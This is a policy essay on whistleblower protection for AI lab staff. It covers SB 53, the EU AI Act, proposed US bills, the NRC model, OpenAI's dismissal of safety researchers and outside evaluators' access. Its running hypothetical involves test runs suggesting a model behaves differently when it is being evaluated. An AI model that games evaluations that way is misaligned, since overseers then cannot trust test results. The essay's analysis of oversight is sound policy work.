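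Nuclear plants have a legal duty to find and correct safety problems, and to report certain defects and events to the NRC. So, like hospitals, they have a standard form for recording anything that looks wrong. The duty falls mainly on the company, so a worker can still keep a suspicion to herself. But the form gives her a routine way to raise it, and gives inspectors records to compare with what they find. An AI lab without this duty may not have such a form.

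Workers who don't trust the company can call the NRC's hotline or speak to any of its employees, as ISHN's *Defining a safety conscious work environment* explains. The NRC tries to protect their names but may have to reveal them if there is an urgent danger, a court orders it or the worker complains of retaliation. An employee can also seek a personal remedy from the Labor Department if she files within 180 days. For AI staff, a confidential route would also need rules on which model designs and test results they may disclose. Otherwise, a researcher who avoids retaliation for raising a concern could still be fired for leaking.

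Even with these powers, an AI overseer would have trouble copying the NRC's first warning sign, because there are only a handful of leading labs to calculate a median from. It would also have to protect its own staff from reprisal, since a frightened inspector might not pass on a researcher's warning. In January 2018 the NRC circulated a 100-page internal study of reprisal and chilling effects among its own employees. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, took it as evidence that the regulator had the same problem as some of the plants it inspects.

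## How AI laws and outside evaluators deal with retaliation

Whistleblower laws deal mainly with the person a company has punished. They do much less for the colleagues who remain, and in AI they may not protect the punished person either. Suppose the researcher with the six odd runs describes them to a friend at a private AI safety organisation, without revealing how the model was built. She contacts no regulator, and her lab dismisses her for the conversation. Her colleagues, who may be considering similar conversations, will want to know whether the lab was allowed to do that.

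### California's SB 53

California's main law on the most capable AI models is SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the law protects whistleblowers who tell a regulator or their employer about a danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. It would not protect the researcher for talking to her friend, because he is neither a regulator nor her employer.

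She might have had little protection even if she had told only her manager. A California State Assembly committee's analysis, written before the bill passed, says a catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material, and the company's model must be likely to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to very large financial damage. Six strange runs suggest that a model may behave differently when someone is testing it, but she would struggle to connect them to harm on that scale.

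The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The bill summary published by CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, says it is for employees who believe in good faith that their information points to such a danger or to a violation. An honest researcher who suspects that her own test software is at fault probably doesn't believe that yet. A more easily alarmed colleague with the same six runs might, and would then have a better claim to protection.

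A researcher may find it easier to report a broken promise than a catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. If the company promised three weeks of testing in its framework and managers allowed only one, the researcher could argue that she was reporting a violation, without having to show that anybody might die.

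According to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, SB 53 protects only "covered" employees, and late amendments narrowed that group. A narrow definition is a particular problem in a lab, where the person who notices a fault may not be on the safety team.

According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a company must send monthly updates to anyone who reports through the anonymous channel and regularly give its officers and directors summaries of the reports and its responses. The monthly updates could make reporting seem less futile, but only the person who reported sees them. Everyone else gets a yearly notice of their rights, and they won't learn from it whether anyone has used those rights successfully.

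### Europe and Congress

The EU's AI Act builds on an existing EU whistleblower protection directive. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, report that people who think someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that enforces it. A private safety organisation is not such an authority, and six unusual runs may not be an infringement.

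A company can also show that it complies with the Act by signing the EU's code of practice. Signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, according to Stelling and colleagues. The office can therefore read what a framework promises about speaking up, but it would need other evidence to find out whether the company keeps those promises.

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal protections mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, such as financial fraud, and usually don't cover warnings about AI safety. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill this gap. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Both were still proposals on 20 August, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower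 Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged Congress to adopt and extend them.

Grassley's bill would protect an employee who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. That threshold is much lower than the one in California's SB 53, under which a flaw that could seriously injure 20 people is not a catastrophic risk unless it could also cause $1 billion in damage. The same flaw could well be a substantial danger to public safety under Grassley's bill. The employee would need only a reasonable belief that the danger exists, and her employer could not use an earlier contract to force the dispute into private arbitration. The defence amendment would also cover contractors.

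Sayidali and colleagues say the proposals protect internal and external reports. But their example of an external report is a warning to a government body, so the researcher should not assume that her friend would count.

| Rule | Status | What the concern must be about | Protects her for telling her friend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law | Catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53 | No |
| Complaints under the EU's AI Act | Law | An infringement of the Act | No, because he is not an authority |
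| AI Whistleblower Protection Act and defence amendment | Proposed, as of August 2026 | A substantial and specific danger | Probably not |

An employee who consults an expert friend outside the lab about a safety problem could improve her position by also telling her manager or a regulator. But if the lab then dismissed her, it could say it did so because she spoke to her friend, and she would have to show that the protected report was the real reason. Colleagues who understand this may avoid outside experts even when they have also reported the problem properly.

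### The argument over private organisations

Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the research group LawAI, commented on OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers before the details were public. Nolan quotes him as writing that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety organisations, and that in his opinion they "probably shouldn't be" protected. Bullock withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to dismiss the researchers.

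There are good reasons to agree with Bullock. A regulator has legal duties and usually rules for handling trade secrets. A private organisation may have neither, and anyone can start one. If the law protected every disclosure to a private organisation, an employee could give a model's design to a friend at a think tank with ties to a rival and call it a safety concern. A lab that couldn't punish this employee would probably let fewer people see its designs.

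The dismissed researchers argue for more openness. Korbak and colleagues wrote that safety staff see risks before anyone else and rely on outside experts to help decide how to respond. They called the freedom to consult those experts "an essential safety mechanism". A regulator might have nobody able to judge whether six runs out of 200 mean anything, while an evaluator such as METR might know within a day. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissals show the danger of self-policing. If the government leaves checking to companies, employees will also have fewer knowledgeable officials to tell, and private organisations will matter more.

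Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for outsiders who test AI models, because companies' terms of service can expose them to bans or lawsuits. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for such a safe harbour in March 2024. It would protect the researcher's friend if he tested the released model himself, but not the researcher for telling him what to look for.

As a compromise, the law could protect disclosures to a short list of approved evaluators who have agreed to keep trade secrets confidential. It could cover only the concern and the evidence needed to check it. The researcher could then share her six runs and the prompts that produced them, but not the model's design. An independent party would need to keep the list, since a government or company that disliked an evaluator's findings would have a reason to leave that evaluator off.

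None of this fits the OpenAI case very well. Korbak and colleagues say that talking to outsiders was part of their jobs, not that they broke a rule to warn the public. OpenAI disputes that it was part of their jobs, and whistleblower law is poorly suited to settling what someone's job included.

### Why a remedy may come too late

A researcher who wins a retaliation case might get her job back or receive compensation, and under SB 53 a court can also award her legal fees. But her colleagues have to decide whether to speak up long before her case is resolved. One of them might have only until Friday to decide whether to write up a result. At the Tennessee Valley Authority, an employee whose case worried the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in July 1997 was back at work by July 2001, and an AI lab could release several generations of models in four years.

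The prospect of compensation can still help. If reporting is worth $30,000 to the researcher and a sanction would cost her $400,000, she would accept a risk of sanction of up to 7.5 percent. If a new law gives her a 25 percent chance of recovering $300,000, the expected cost of a sanction falls to $325,000, and she would accept a risk of about 9 percent. But she put the risk at nearly 10 percent after seeing a colleague punished, so she still keeps quiet. If she were certain to recover the $300,000, she would accept a risk of 30 percent.

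The law would reassure a dissenter's colleagues mainly if they expected it to work, and they can't be sure it will until somebody has won a case. If the first case ends in a confidential settlement, they will learn only that it is over. A foreign researcher who had to leave the country within 60 days may not benefit much from winning two years later. Keeping people on full pay until a court or arbitrator decides would help sooner, though a lab would sometimes pay someone who really had leaked its secrets.

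Retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one can prove Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal from OpenAI was retaliation, "and that is its own message to everyone still inside the company". OpenAI denies that the dismissal was linked to the concerns Beiermeister raised.

### Thirty whistleblowers and a proposed office

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked at what happened to whistleblowers in other industries. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries from 1978 to 2020. They spent about two hours on each case, reading interviews and news reports, and gave a range where the sources were unclear.

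| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Fear of retaliation discouraged them | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act discouraged them | 40–83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The ranges for fear and doubt overlap almost completely, so the study can't show which matters more. It also covered only famous whistleblowers, so it left out anyone whom fear had silenced. The low figure for anonymity may only mean that anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous. Beri and Baker also collected information about colleagues who had chosen not to report, which would have been the most useful data for judging a chilling effect, but they found it too sparse and imprecise to publish.

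Beri and Baker's ten recommendations include banning retaliation, accepting anonymous tips and paying whistleblowers a share of any resulting fine. The US financial regulators they take as a model pay 10 to 30 percent. At those rates, a whistleblower would get $100,000 to $300,000 of California's maximum fine for one violation, less than the $400,000 a sanction might cost the researcher. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share for a similar reason. But whatever the share, a researcher who reported the six odd runs would be paid only if the report led to a fine, and most early warnings won't.

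A proposal to give potential whistleblowers advice would suit her better. An adviser at a government office could tell her whether her evidence was strong enough to report and whom she could safely tell, so she wouldn't have to ask a friend. The office would probably need plenty of staff to answer her by Friday. The main US financial regulator received about 25,000 tips in 2024, and critics say the team that sorts them has 30 to 50 people, which means at least 500 tips each.

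### Safeguards for the colleagues who remain

A lab that changed how it disciplines people could reassure colleagues much sooner than a court could. The measures below are based on what frightens colleagues and on practice in other industries, and how well they would work in a lab is uncertain.

Korbak and colleagues requested clear rules for contact with evaluators. Such rules could let a lab's staff freely share test results that reveal nothing about a model's design, and name someone who can approve anything else the same day. Same-day approval matters because evaluators' access can be brief. According to Nolan, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, into the company for six days after the Hugging Face break-in. Waiting two days for permission to answer a question would have used up a third of that time.

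A list of approved organisations would not be enough. OpenAI reportedly investigated the researchers' Signal chats with an outsider, Ryan Greenblatt. He worked at Redwood at the time, according to Constantin (2026) in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, so OpenAI had invited in his employer. That doesn't make every message to him legitimate, but it shows why the rules should specify the information and the purpose as well as the recipient. The lab should also date each version of the rules and judge people by the one that applied when they acted.

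Clear rules also make legitimate discipline easier, because someone who sends model designs to an outsider can't claim to have misunderstood what was allowed. But a nervous lab might write rules so strict that nobody talks to evaluators at all.

Someone outside the manager's chain of command could review any proposed dismissal of a person who has recently raised a safety concern, as the board at Millstone did. It would be most useful for the reviewer to ask how the lab had treated other people accused of the same misconduct. If four employees had received warnings for forwarding confidential files to their personal email, the lab would need a good explanation for dismissing a fifth who had done the same but had also objected to a release.

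A lab can review a dismissal without leaving its secrets exposed. If it suspects a leak, it can cut off the employee's access within minutes, keep paying her and take a week to decide whether to dismiss her. Deciding which employees qualify for review is harder. If signing a petition were enough, OpenAI would have had to review the dismissal of any of 394 signers. Limiting review to employees who recorded a concern about a specific problem in the past year would be more manageable. Some employees might file a trivial concern to protect themselves, but they would gain only a week's delay.

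Korbak said nobody put the reasons for his dismissal in writing. A written reason given on the day of the dismissal makes it harder for a company to change its account later and gives the dismissed person something definite to answer. It helps colleagues only if they learn the reason too. The lab could tell them which rule the person broke and roughly how, without describing the secret involved, and let the person decide whether to release the rest. Some people will refuse for privacy reasons, and colleagues may then assume the worst about either side.

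**Direct access to a board committee.** Directors already have a duty to protect the company's secrets, so an employee can tell them things she could not tell an outsider. They can also overrule the executives, which makes this the best of the four measures against futility. A committee could meet safety staff every month without their managers and accept anonymous messages between meetings. But most directors could not judge six unusual runs alone. If they asked the researcher's manager for help, he would quickly guess who had spoken to them, so the committee would need its own technical adviser.

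A lab should probably start with the rules on evaluators, because they take few resources and reach everyone before anyone has been punished. Written reasons for a dismissal are weakest on their own, since a colleague who distrusts the company will also distrust its letter. An outside reviewer would make the letter more believable, unless the reviewer approved every dismissal for years and colleagues came to see the review as a formality.

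### What labs promise in writing

Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria, one of which was whether staff could speak up.

| Company | Score for speaking up | What the framework promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | Anonymous reports, protection from retaliation, a route to the board, and no contracts that stop people raising safety concerns publicly |
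| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 90% | Anonymous reports and prompt responses |
| Microsoft | 75% | Anonymous reports and protection from retaliation |
| xAI | 75% | Protection for whistleblowers, including those who warn government agencies of imminent threats |
| OpenAI | 25% | A whistleblower policy, but no promise not to retaliate |

Most of the others scored 10 percent or less. OpenAI scored much higher on board oversight, at 90 percent, because its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from executives and the board can reverse their decisions. The three researchers addressed their letter to that committee, among others, only after OpenAI had dismissed them.

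The grades describe documents, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's practice may be better or worse. OpenAI may have promised its staff protection in a policy outside its framework. Anthropic's 90 percent doesn't show whether anyone there has used the anonymous route, or what happened to anyone who did. Anthropic and xAI also revised their frameworks during the study, and some of xAI's commitments became weaker.

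A written promise not to retaliate may still be worth having in a California company's framework, because the company risks a fine for violating that framework. A dismissed researcher could try to argue that the company had broken state law, even if her concern fell far short of a catastrophic risk. It is unclear what counts as a violation, which makes it hard to predict whether that argument would succeed and gives companies a reason to promise less.

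### How much access evaluators get

An evaluator who works inside a lab could hear about problems that staff are afraid to put in writing, as the NRC's resident inspectors can. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access after the break-in, but too briefly for much of that. A letter to OpenAI published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited The New York Times and objected that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and provided data on only one week of the agents' activity. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, pointed out in his own letter that METR had listed as an open question whether the incident was part of a broader pattern (Casar).

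On 12 September Sam Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. According to Nolan, Anthropic said the same month that it would let outside evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices and assess its models. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify giving evaluators less access.

The contracts that OpenAI was finalising with outside evaluators in October could fill a gap in the law by authorising any employee to tell the evaluators about a safety problem and letting the evaluators interview staff privately. Under such a contract, the researcher in the test case would have had an authorised outsider to talk to. The contract could also forbid the lab to ask who had spoken.

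An outside evaluator with employee-like access may be able to read the lab's test results and still have no right to publish what she finds. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded promised to let outside evaluators write their findings without interference. A lab that can end an evaluator's access has some power over her, much as it does over its employees. Fixed terms would help, as would an agreement that the lab must explain any early termination to its board and a regulator.

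### What overseers should ask for

On 29 October 2026, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin reports that they asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They asked what the three researchers had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November.

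OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly. It did answer an earlier letter about the security incidents, which Casar and dozens of colleagues sent in August, but Rep. Casar's office (2026) called that answer insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs they requested. Members of Congress who write on their own behalf can't force a company to answer, but investigators have more power to demand answers. Nolan reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, and California's attorney general had already sent OpenAI a subpoena.

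Answers to the lawmakers' questions about what the three had shared could help establish whether the dismissals were fair. An overseer needs other information too to learn how a sanction affected the rest of the team.

| What to request | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The rule the person broke, its date, and how the lab treated others who broke it | Whether critics receive harsher punishments |
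| Every safety concern the person had raised in the past year, and who is handling each one now | Whether a known problem has been dropped |
| What managers told the rest of the staff, and when | Whether colleagues can tell what is forbidden |
| Reports per quarter for the previous two years, without those by people who have left, alongside incidents detected independently | Whether the reporting rate has changed |
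| Results and response rates from surveys run by an outsider | Whether colleagues are afraid or think reporting is futile |
| Private interviews with colleagues whom the overseer chooses | Which subjects people now avoid |

The question about unfinished concerns is the most urgent. If the lab dismisses the only person investigating a fault, the fault may go unexamined even if none of her colleagues is afraid. An overseer can ask this question on the first day, without judging whether she deserved to be dismissed.

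A lab has reason to limit who sees confidential answers, but confidentiality is a poor reason for giving none. If the lab says it punished someone for leaking, an overseer could read the evidence on the lab's premises and publish only whether it supported that reason. She should also keep the names of the colleagues she interviews confidential, since a manager could use them to find critics. She would be wise to make the same requests after demotions and transfers that get no press coverage.

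The House Democrats gave OpenAI 15 days to answer, which is long enough to find a policy or an email but too short to show whether reporting has fallen. A safety team that normally files 12 reports a quarter would file about two in that time, so an overseer should ask for the reporting figures again six months and a year later.
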